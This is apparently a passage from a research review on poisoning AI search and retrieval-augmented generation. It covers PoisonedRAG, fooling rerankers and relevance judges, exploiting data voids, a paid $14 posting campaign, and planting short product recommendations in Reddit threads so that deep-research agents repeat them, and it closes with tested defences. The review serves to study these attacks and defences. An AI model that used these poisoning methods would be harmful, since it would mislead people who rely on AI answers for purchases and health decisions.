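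In a keyword association attack, the theme gets the page retrieved, and the brand name is retrieved with it. Retrievers rank pages higher when they contain words from the question, and a shopper who asks for "the best wristband for tracking sleep" doesn't mention the Apollo-9. Repeating "Apollo-9" doesn't raise a page's BM25 score on that query, and may pull its embedding away from the question. First Page Sage's short statements, which pair a hot tub with the phrase "highest-rated for sciatica", suit such a retriever well because they are brief and contain the one unusual word that a person with sciatica is likely to use.

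### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) makes this division explicit with two conditions that a planted text must meet. Under the *retrieval condition*, the text must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question. Under the *generation condition*, a model that reads the text must give the attacker's answer.

A text that only copies the question is easy to retrieve but gives the model no information to use in its answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from a copy of the question followed by a passage of about 30 words, which GPT-4 wrote to support a false answer. For example, one passage described Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. Making these texts required no access to the retriever or the model under attack. A second version, which used the retriever's internal parameters to improve the first part of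 the text, performed about as well.

The researchers tested the method on three public collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. They took 100 factual questions from each and used GPT-4 to write a wrong answer to each question. They then added five texts per question to the collection, and the retriever returned five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. These figures count any response that contains the attacker's answer. When the researchers checked GPT-4's responses on Natural Questions by hand, the attack's success rate with that model fell from 97% to 92%.

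Their comparison with simpler attacks shows what each part contributed on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question followed by false passage | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, the false passages alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time, so copying the question added nothing, perhaps because the passages already repeated enough of the names in it.

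The high success rates depend on how many of the retrieved passages are planted. When five texts were planted and the retriever returned five passages, the model often read only planted texts. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return 50 passages, so that about one in ten was planted, the success rate on HotpotQA was 41%. The exact wording of the questions mattered less. When they had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after the texts were planted, success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO, so an attacker doesn't need to guess exactly what people will type.

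The most important assumption is still that the attacker can add texts to the collection. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker could do this by editing Wikipedia or running a website, and they cite an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents are open to malicious editing. In their experiments, however, they inserted the texts directly. The basic system also had no reranker, and the questions had a single correct answer, unlike "Which wristband should I buy?"

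PoisonedRAG is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2023 and later studies have changed most of its conditions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

Zheng and colleagues used ordinary-looking pages instead of pages that copied the question. For each of 247 queries, they took five pages from Google's top results and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one to include a specific false claim. They discarded rewrites that read unnaturally or strayed too far from the original, which left only about 27% of the misleading ones. The attack success rate averaged 55.7% across three recent open-weight models. An answer scored half a point if it hedged the false claim or gave it alongside the truth.

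That is well below PoisonedRAG's rates, but the attacker had only one of the five pages, and the model could check it against four legitimate ones. Like most such experiments, this one gave the model the page directly instead of having it search. The invented-concept test by Liu and colleagues did include the search, but only on a subject with no competing pages. Neither study tests both search and answering on a question that many pages cover.

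### Rerankers and relevance judges

A dense retriever encodes a page before anyone has asked a question. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can check whether the passage answers the question. This takes more computing time, so services apply it only to a shortlist. Some rerankers are small models trained to output a relevance score. Services can also prompt a general-purpose language model to grade the passage, and a model used this way is called a *relevance judge*. Researchers mostly use relevance judges to replace the people who label test data, but the task is the same as a reranker's.

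*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance grades from nine language models with those from human assessors, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Most of the models labelled more passages relevant than the assessors did. The assessors labelled about 33% of the passages relevant, compared with 53% for GPT-4 with a basic prompt and 84% for Cohere's Command-R+. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for passages it correctly labelled irrelevant.

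This pattern suggested that the words themselves were influencing the models, so Alaofi and colleagues tested them on nonsense passages. Each passage consisted of 100 words drawn at random from a body of American English, with the query inserted at a random point. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages as perfectly relevant. More detailed prompts reduced the error, and GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model, largely avoided it.

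They also inserted queries into real but irrelevant passages. The models accepted these more often than nonsense passages, though GPT-4 usually gave them only a 1. Starting a nonsense passage with a false claim that it contained the exact answer worked less well than inserting the query's own words. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave passages with this claim a 0.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, applied similar tricks to five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two relevance judges. They took random passages, put the full query at the start one, two or three times, and measured how far each passage rose. The retrievers had to rank it against a whole collection of passages, and the rerankers against a shortlist of 100 that BM25 had already selected. These are the results for some of the models:

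| Model and measure | Query inserted once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (retriever): passage in top five | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% |
| BGE-large (retriever): passage in top five | 1.4% | 19.6% | 34.0% |
| MonoT5-base (reranker): passage in top five | 26.6% | 51.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o (judge): graded 2 or 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B (judge): graded 2 or 3 | 1.4% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

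Repetition clearly helped here, even though its benefit shrinks quickly under BM25. The passages were short, so three copies of the query made up a large part of the text. Tamber and Lin tested at most three copies, so their results don't show where the gains level off. Inserting the full query worked better than inserting only its keywords, and it worked best at the start of the passage. With one insertion at the start, MonoT5-base ranked the passage in the top five 26.6% of the time, compared with 3.7% when the query came at the end. Oddly, scrambled words were often easier to promote than real prose. With three insertions, BGE-base ranked 74.6% of scrambled passages in its top five.

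Pages made up only of keywords almost never fooled the two language models, so a service that uses one of them as its last check will probably reject such pages. But vendors no longer write this way. The articles that the Liqing software produced for the Apollo-9 were readable and on topic.

Another of Tamber and Lin's experiments, which comes closer to such articles, added one random, unrelated sentence to the start of passages that did answer the query. GPT-4o graded 53.2% of these as perfectly relevant and 97.9% as a 2 or better. When GPT-4o had also written the original passages, at about 100 words each, it graded 98.6% as perfectly relevant. The four rerankers put these generated passages in the top five between 65% and 84% of the time.

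Tamber and Lin seem too harsh in treating all of this as the models being fooled. On the grading scale, a 2 is for a passage whose answer may be "hidden amongst extraneous information", which arguably makes it the correct grade here. Only the 3s look like mistakes. But the result still gives reason to doubt that a reranker will stop planted advertising. A reranker scores a passage on whether it helps with the question, and a decent guide to wristbands does help, even if one sentence in it is a paid advertisement. That sentence is also on topic, so there is less reason to mark the passage down for it than for a random sentence.

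All the judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Tamber and Lin found that larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to fool. GPT-4o resisted inserted queries, but it gave full marks to passages with a stray sentence more than twice as often as the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 pipeline still uses BGE-large, one of the retrievers Tamber and Lin tested.

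### Why data voids make all this easier

A retriever that has to return five passages returns the five highest-scoring ones, even when all of them are poor matches for the query. In a data void, a planted article therefore only has to outrank pages about other topics.

This advantage is very large because BM25 gives rare words more weight. Suppose a collection holds a million pages, of which 10,000 contain "cup" and 10, all planted, contain "Quanjiade", the name of the smart cup that a Chinese reporter invented. The IDF of "cup" is then about 4.6, and that of "Quanjiade" is about 11.5. For the query "Quanjiade cup", a planted page of average length that uses each word once scores about 16.1. A genuine page about cups that never mentions the brand can score at most about 10.1 (2.2 × 4.6), however often it repeats "cup", so all ten planted pages rank above it.

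Embeddings may represent an unfamiliar name imprecisely. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that dense retrievers favour common names over rare ones. But many systems combine embeddings with word matching, which can match the name exactly.

Voids also lack evidence that would contradict the planted pages. When Zou and colleagues had their retriever return 50 passages, the attack weakened because most were clean and some presumably contained the right answer. In a void, at least 40 of the 50 passages don't mention the product. That leaves the model with only the planted account of the Quanjiade, as happened with the hot-dog ranking.

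The attacker still has to wait for the search company to collect the page. In the invented-concept experiment by Liu and colleagues, the services that cited the posts took between 24 hours and more than five days to cite them.

Whether a void exists depends more on the question than on the subject. Even in a crowded product category, there may be no honest page about a feature that a vendor made up last week. An invented name does little to reach new customers, since nobody searches for a product they haven't heard of. It works well on someone who has just seen an ad and asks an AI system whether the product is any good, which is roughly what the first Apollo-9 test did.

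Query fan-out may create more openings for these attacks, because it can turn a broad question that thousands of pages answer into narrow searches that few pages answer. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens.

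## Where the pages are posted and whether volume matters

A well-worded page does little for a seller if AI search services rarely use the site that hosts it. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the choice of site matters. Liu and colleagues, of Fudan University, published articles on real websites and checked whether ten AI search services picked them up. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated adding a sentence to a forum page that search engines already return.

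### Which sites the services cite

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked each of the ten services 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English. They divided the questions equally among product recommendations, technical documentation, news and opinion. The answers contained 17,211 citations of pages on 6,356 sites.

The 20 most-cited sites accounted for 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's, with the other services in between. Baijiahao, a blogging platform owned by Baidu, supplied 20.0% of Wenxin's citations. ChatGPT's top source, Wikipedia, supplied only 3.2%.

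Some services cite their parent company's sites far more than other services do. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, 13.7 times the share among the other services. Doubao took 25.9% from ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times the share among the others. These figures don't show whether the companies promote their own sites deliberately or just find them easier to collect.

The top sites also differ between services. The researchers compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Google's AI answers and Grok shared eight of their top ten, an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Across all pairs of services, the average for the top 20 was 0.20, or about seven shared sites. A campaign aimed at Doubao therefore needs a different set of sites from one aimed at ChatGPT.

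Grok produced more than a third of the 17,211 citations, so totals for individual sites partly reflect which sites it tends to cite. Reddit's 572 citations came from only four of the ten services, while all ten cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice site that received 268 citations in total.

### How easily a new account can post

On average, ordinary users can publish on about eight of the ten sites that a service cites most. The researchers checked the sites but not each cited page, so users may not have written those pages.

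In April, they tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to post up to 20 harmless items from each account. They rated the barriers to opening an account and to posting as low or medium on 15 platforms. Posts appeared within minutes or with no visible review on 18 platforms. Baijiahao asked for a phone number and allowed 15 posts a day.

Some of the most valuable sites were harder to use. Toutiao, a ByteDance news platform and Doubao's top source, requires 1,000 followers and an average of 50 reads per article. Reddit was the top source for both Google's AI answers and Grok, but it expects new accounts to earn points from other users' votes, and its communities delete posts freely.

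### Tracing an answer to a post

Liu and colleagues put *markers* in their articles, which were names, phrases or numbers that appeared nowhere else, so that they could trace an answer to a particular post. One set of articles described an invented engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol. It supposedly reduced cavitation in fuel tanks by 94.7%, according to a numbered white paper from an institute that doesn't exist. An answer that repeats the white paper's number almost certainly draws on those articles.

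Before publishing, the researchers asked all ten services about the invented topics and calculated

PKD = (services that gave a substantive answer) / 10

PKD stands for *prior knowledge density*, and the researchers required a value below 0.05. With ten services, only zero meets this threshold, so they excluded a topic if even one service gave any information about it. For subjects that people already discuss, they applied the same test to the markers and also searched the web for them.

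They then measured the *cite rate*, the share of answers that link to at least one of their articles, and the *marker appearance rate*, the share whose text contains a marker. The second is closer to what a seller wants, since a reader may never open the link.

### What happened to the articles

The main test used 27 articles on three topics, posted on nine platforms that the services often cited. The researchers drafted the articles with ChatGPT and edited them to fit a template with subheadings, questions and answers, and signs of authority such as statistics. They then queried the services every day for a week.

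| Topic | Services that cited an article | Cite rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept (Cactus Gravity Protocol) | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion (will AI replace junior programmers?) | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product (an ergonomic keyboard) | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages exclude services that never cited the topic, and for the other services they count only answers from the day of the first citation onward. Over the full week and all ten services, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If the answers were spread evenly over the topics, the full-week citation rates were about 39% for the concept, 5% for the opinion and 9% for the keyboard.

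The keyboard is the closest of the three to the Apollo-9 wristband. Although nobody had written about it before, only Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen cited pages about it, and the answers rarely repeated those pages' claims. The questions may explain this, since the Cactus Gravity Protocol was a data void, while there are thousands of other pages about which keyboard to buy. Liu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

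A citation also didn't guarantee influence. After first citing the invented concept, Doubao repeated a marker in 65.7% of its answers. Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a marker.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a theme park and a late-night soymilk stall. They posted one article about each topic on the Chinese portal Sohu, one on YouTube and one on CSDN, a site for programmers. Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation. Across all services and seven days, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited an article and 28.8% contained a marker. Both percentages include all answers, whether or not an article had already been cited.

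The product that failed was an aroma storage box called Muxi Yige, which got no citations or markers in 210 answers. The services seem to have misread or rewritten the name, so they never found the articles. DeepSeek cited nothing in the main test or the repeat.

Deleting an article didn't immediately remove it from the answers. The researchers took down the original 27 articles after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on day 15, when the test ended. Doubao may have been using stored copies.

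### One article on a good site, or twenty on a poor one

To isolate the effect of placement, Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of articles about five obscure travel destinations, matched in structure, length and timing. They posted one article from each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on one that the services rarely or never cited. If only the article on the often-cited site showed up, the researchers added more articles to the other site until one of the ten services cited an article there or repeated a marker.

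The well-placed article appeared first in all five pairs. The best of the weaker sites needed 20 articles to appear at all. The worst, a self-hosted WordPress blog, got no citations within a week even with 40 articles.

In their abstract, the researchers say that one article had greater citation impact than over 20 poorly placed ones. That claim is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports, because they compared how many articles it took to appear once, not how often the articles appeared afterwards. They do warn against treating 20 to 1 as a general ratio.

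Another weakness is that each pair had one favourable article about a destination and one unfavourable one. The researchers write that they balanced which site got which, but in their appendix summaries, the well-placed articles all describe attractions such as cheap meals and striking ruins, while the poorly placed ones all describe drawbacks such as pollution and high prices. A service that preferred favourable travel advice would therefore have widened the gap. I still expect placement to explain most of a result as lopsided as one article against 40.

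### More articles on the same site

In another test, the researchers kept the site the same and varied the number of articles. They invented six pieces of equipment for a powered exoskeleton, published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 articles about them on Sohu, and asked all ten services five questions about each piece. The citation counts were 24, 61, 65, 80, 98 and 128, so 20 times as many articles got 5.3 times as many citations.

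Even that overstates how many more answers cited the articles. Each product was tested with five questions on ten services, which makes 50 answers. An answer can cite a single article only once, so the first product's 24 citations came from 24 answers. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the articles, and Google cited only the smallest batches, so the largest batch's 128 citations came from at most 35 answers, an average of more than 3.6 each. The largest batch was therefore cited in less than 50% more answers than the single article, and most of the additional citations came from answers that cited several articles.

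For a seller, that can still be worth paying for, since four links look like four sources. But each batch promoted a different product at a different time, so some products may have been easier to find. The trend also varied by service, with Wenxin and Doubao citing the batch of 15 more often than the batch of 20.

### What $14 bought

The researchers also hired a vendor. They invented a research technique, PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography, confirmed that none of the ten services had information about it, and posed as scientists who wanted more visibility for a paper. They chose the cheapest option, at $14.

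They paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had published 13 posts, with five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news site Yidianzixun, and one each on CSDN and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated its markers.

The vendor used existing accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. This explains how it could publish on Toutiao, where new accounts can't, and suggests that clients are partly paying for access to established accounts. The vendor also combined volume with placement, since the services often cited four of the five sites it used.

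This was one purchase on a subject with no competing pages, and the confirmed result came from one service. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably steer an arbitrary answer, ranking or recommendation this way. They also expect their percentages to change as the services do, but think the concentration of citations and the low barriers to posting will last longer.

### Adding a sentence to a page that keeps coming up

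A seller can avoid much of the difficulty of getting a new page retrieved by adding text to a page that search engines already return. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, studied this with *deep-research agents*, AI systems that break a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. They ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 subjects, including antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel an internet contract.

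An attacker can't predict the searches that an agent will make, but the same pages often come up anyway. The researchers measured this with a page's *recurrence*:

ρ(u) = (questions for which the agent retrieved page u) / (questions in the group)

Pages to which ordinary users can add text (user-generated content, or UGC) made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and most of them were on Reddit. Some pages came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. The number of recurring pages varied with the subject. STORM found 48 UGC pages that came up for at least two of the questions about cancelling a Comcast contract, but only one such page for weight-loss supplements.

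A high recurrence doesn't guarantee that the added sentence will affect the report, because the agent may ignore it or cut it off. The researchers therefore split the chance of success into two parts:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention, given exposure)

*Exposure* means the agent's search returned the altered page, and *mention* means the report named the attacker's product. The equation holds exactly in their data because no report named a product without exposure.

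The researchers thought it unethical to plant false claims on the live web, so they built a program called GEOSTORM that sits between the agent and the search engine. When the agent searches the real web and the results include the target page, GEOSTORM adds the planted text to the agent's copy of the page. Otherwise it changes nothing. The planted text can't get the page into the results, and no real reader sees it.

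In one test, researchers added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search result for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine" and cited the thread.

### How often the sentence reached the report

In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to a search snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. In another test, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads.

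| Test | Agent | Exposure | Mention, given exposure | Mention in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words in one page's snippet | Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| | STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| 130 words at the end of full threads, three pages targeted | Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| | STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| | OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

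The last column is the one that matters to someone using the agent. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 13 words can get the attacker's content cited in 38% to 51% of reports. Those numbers match the conditional mention rates, but 22% to 37% of all reports named the product.

Even the overall rates from the snippet test assume that the planted words appear in the snippet every time the page comes up. A search engine chooses which words of a page to show, and it may never show a new comment deep in a long thread. The full-thread test avoids this problem. In that test, the planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved, and the researchers placed it at the end, where an agent is most likely to miss it.

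Two other choices favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the target pages from records of the agents' own searches, which an outsider wouldn't have. They also ran all three agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In Chen and colleagues' tests, success rates varied widely between models, so the conditional rates here could be very different with a current model.

Longer text helped the attack only up to a point. On the questions about cancelling a Comcast contract, Co-STORM named the invented service in 15% of exposed reports when the text was about 8 words long, and in all of them when it was 21 words, about the length of one sentence. STORM's rate rose from 43% to 89% over the same lengths, then fell to 76% when the text was about 131 words long.

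In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says such short texts work because they resemble the user's question, which he says strongly influences language models. They are also hard to moderate because, as Zhang points out in the same article, a moderator can't easily tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one. Reddit replied that it has systems for detecting coordinated manipulation. The Cornell tests didn't measure how long a planted comment would stay up, and a comment that moderators delete before a search engine collects it would have no effect.

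The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without altering the live web, but they examined the agents' citations. Pages with user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini therefore seems to give attackers more opportunities, though neither number measures how often an attack would work.

### The supplement test

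In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that moderators of a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on themselves with supplements and drugs, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI search. One moderator later sent 404 Media an example. A user had posted screenshots from an app while asking for advice about cholesterol, waited for replies, and then added a link to the app. The moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post.

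Zhang and colleagues then tested how such a campaign might affect a research agent, Co-STORM, by giving it 460 questions collected from posts on Reddit's supplement forums. They again put the planted text in the search snippet, this time writing it as if from a user who had switched to an invented compound and felt better.

The agent received the text for 99 of the questions, an exposure rate of 21.5%. It named the compound in 46 reports, 46.5% of the exposed ones and 10.0% of the total. The 46.5% rate is close to the 50.6% in the main test, so nearly all of the drop came from lower exposure. Real questions about supplements vary more than rewordings of a single question, and one page can't come up for all of them.

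### Three defences that the Cornell researchers tried

The simplest defence was to block UGC sites. The researchers made Co-STORM ignore eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which stops this attack when it uses pages on those sites. The average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because the agent didn't search for replacements. The reports' average score, given by a language model on a scale of 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

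Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that blocking harms quality, arguing that the scores mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, especially for questions about restaurants or dating apps, but they haven't measured that loss, and blocking appears to do little harm by their own scores.

The researchers also tried to detect planted text before the agent uses it. One common method measures *perplexity*, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and can catch attacks that use garbled strings of words. They used perplexity and two related measures to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68. The planted snippets were more predictable than the ordinary ones, so a filter that removed unpredictable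 text would discard real users' comments and keep the advertising.

A language model could check each snippet instead. The researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only UGC pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered every page. They didn't test whether the check would catch the planted text.

The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Reports that named the attacker's product had similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89 with clean reports on the same question, while clean reports on different questions from the same group scored 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline, since answers to the same question should resemble each other more than answers to different questions. Even so, measuring overall similarity is unlikely to detect one added recommendation,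 because the addition changes so little of a long report.

### Why one personal page worked when 40 posts did not

Germain's single hot-dog page appeared in AI answers within a day, while none of the 40 articles on the WordPress blog in the Fudan test did. Self-hosting alone can't explain the difference, because AI search also cites companies' own product lists.

Competition probably matters a lot. Germain's page filled a data void, whereas the WordPress articles described real places and competed with an article on a better site. Liu and colleagues didn't post any of their invented concepts on a self-hosted site, so they never tested one under Germain's conditions.

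The websites may also have differed in how soon search engines visited them. Germain told Pierre-Louis that his site doesn't get much traffic, but it already existed, and a search engine may revisit a site it knows sooner than it discovers a new one. Liu and colleagues describe their low-ranking sites only by how rarely the services had cited them, so it is unclear whether any search engine had collected the WordPress articles by the end of the week. Publishing the same invented fact on an old personal site, a new one and Sohu would distinguish between these explanations, but neither study did this.

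### When volume helps

Suppose each article has a chance p of being retrieved for a question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n articles gets through is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is zero, as it may have been for the WordPress blog, publishing more articles doesn't help. If p is 3%, publishing 20 articles raises the overall chance to 46%, so volume can make up for a poor site at some expense. If p is 60%, the first article adds more to the overall chance than all later articles combined.

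In practice the gains are smaller, because articles on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. When Zhang and colleagues altered the snippets of three pages instead of one, exposure was 66% for Co-STORM, 88% for STORM and 79% for OmniThink, compared with the 94%, 99% and 92% predicted by the formula. Part of the shortfall is because the second and third pages came up less often than the first, and some questions return hardly any UGC pages. Mentions across all reports rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

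Placement therefore matters more than volume when a service rarely uses a site, and a seller has to get it right first. Volume is more useful on sites the service already uses, where articles written for different questions can cover more of what people ask, and several articles on one question can fill an answer with links that seem to agree. Neither study measured this for an established product category.

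## How repeated text becomes a recommendation

Once planted articles get past the reranker, the model receives them together with the shopper's question and the other pages the service kept. This combined text is the model's *context*. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely ones.

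Suppose a user asks "Which wristband is best for tracking sleep?" and the model has written "For tracking sleep, a good choice is the". A product name should come next. A mechanism called *attention* lets the model draw on related words earlier in the text, so names that appear close to "tracking sleep" in the retrieved pages become more probable. If four of six pages mention the Apollo-9 near that phrase, "Apollo-9" is a likely continuation. The model then draws its reasons from the same pages, such as accurate readings or satisfied customers, because those claims surround the name wherever it appears.

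"Logic of association" is a reasonable name for this because the procedure doesn't require the model to verify a claim before repeating it. A planted article can work without evidence if it puts the name, the theme and a favourable claim into one sentence the model can use.

Keyword association depends on more than which words occur together. A page that reads "we found no evidence that the Apollo-9 can track sleep" mentions both the product and sleep tracking, but makes a recommendation less likely. Models also learn associations in training, so they may recommend a famous brand over an unknown one that more pages mention. Some models also seem to discount doubtful pages, since the same attacks had widely different success rates across models in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

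### What five agreeing pages are worth

Agreement among several pages is good evidence if their authors reached their views separately. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on that condition. In its odds form it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of seeing a page like this one if the claim is true, divided by the probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pages are independent given whether the claim is true.

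Take the claim that a little-known wristband is the most accurate sleep tracker on sale, and start with odds of 1 to 50. The service retrieves five pages that praise the band, and each favours the claim 3 to 1. If five people tested the band separately, the odds become

(1/50) × 3⁵ = 243/50 ≈ 4.9 to 1

which is a probability of about 83%. If one person wrote all five pages, only the first counts, because the other four would exist whether or not the claim was true. The odds are then

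(1/50) × 3 = 0.06 to 1

or about 6%. Even this flatters a paid campaign. A vendor would praise the band in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay near 1 to 50.

A shopper usually doesn't know whether pages come from independent reviewers or one writer, but even a small chance of a single writer changes the result. Suppose an independent reviewer praises the band with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, while one writer's five pages always agree with each other. If there is a 1% chance that one writer produced all five pages, unanimous praise multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 36, bringing them to 0.7 to 1. If the chance is 10%, it multiplies them by 6.4, bringing them to 0.13 to 1. Five independent reviewers would all praise an undeserving band only about once in 3,000 times, but one writer with five accounts could post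 the same praise in an afternoon, so unanimous praise for an unlikely claim is partly evidence that the pages have a common origin.

Language models don't carry out this calculation when they write an answer, and their confidence follows the evidence only loosely. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which tests models against the norms of Bayesian reasoning, reports that conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but not by a statistically significant amount. Testing how models treat evidence that shares an origin would require a different experiment.

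### Repetition against credibility

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how source labels affect a model's choice between conflicting facts. The researchers gave models two tables about an invented person, product or organisation that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth, and asked which version was right. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. The researchers then labelled each table with an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social-media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. They measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer, across 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables and 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

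The models generally ranked sources labeled as government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals. They also ranked newspapers higher if they had a larger circulation, and users higher if they had more followers. So the models use information about who is speaking, which a theory based only on association would not predict.

Repetition then reversed the ranking. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and varied how the social-media claim appeared:

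| Presentation of the social-media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points | Which source the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 | Government |

These results are the opposite of what the wristband calculation implies. A second copy from the same user had almost the full effect even though it adds no evidence, while a second witness, which does add evidence, had little effect when the model saw the text only once. The models responded mainly to repeated text. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the *illusory truth effect* in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

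The researchers also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition, which weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. In Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

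Another of their tests suggests that a model's stated view of a source's credibility is a poor guide to how it will use that source. They asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the replies with the models' earlier behaviour. The replies showed a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 of 195 comparisons, but the opposite preference in 38.

This is the closest experiment to the false-consensus problem, but it differs from a shopping question in two important ways. The models had to pick an answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and gave no sources, eight of the 13 models assigned that option a probability below 10%, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which a service could delete, whereas a competent vendor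 words each article differently. The result shows that copies can outweigh a better source, but not how much forty paraphrased articles would shift a recommendation from a current commercial service.

Nor is repetition always necessary. In Counter-GEO-Bench, the test by Zheng and colleagues, a single misleading page among five was often enough.

Asking a model to rate its sources first may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small preliminary test in which a model assessed the trustworthiness of each retrieved document before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the score was already high and nobody had planted documents to deceive the model. But the result gives no reason to expect that a general instruction to consider credibility would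 stop an attack.

Wan and colleagues (2024) studied what makes a page's content convincing to a model when pages disagree. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) summarise the result in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, writing that models often prefer text that closely overlaps with the user's request, in meaning or word for word. If so, a heading such as "the best wristband for tracking sleep" helps a page twice, first when the retriever compares the page with the question and again when the model weighs it against other pages.

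### Which wording gets a page into the answer

The first large test of wording came from Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*. They compiled 10,000 queries, and keyword stuffing was one of nine ways in which they rewrote one of the five pages that the model received. They calculated that page's share of the answer as follows:

visibility(c) = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/|S|) / Σ |s|

The numerator sums over the sentences that cite page c. For each sentence s, |s| is its word count and pos(s) is its position in the answer, while |S| is the number of sentences in the answer. The denominator is the answer's total word count. The exponential weight falls from nearly 1 for the first sentence of a long answer to about 0.37 for the last. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the pages in an answer.

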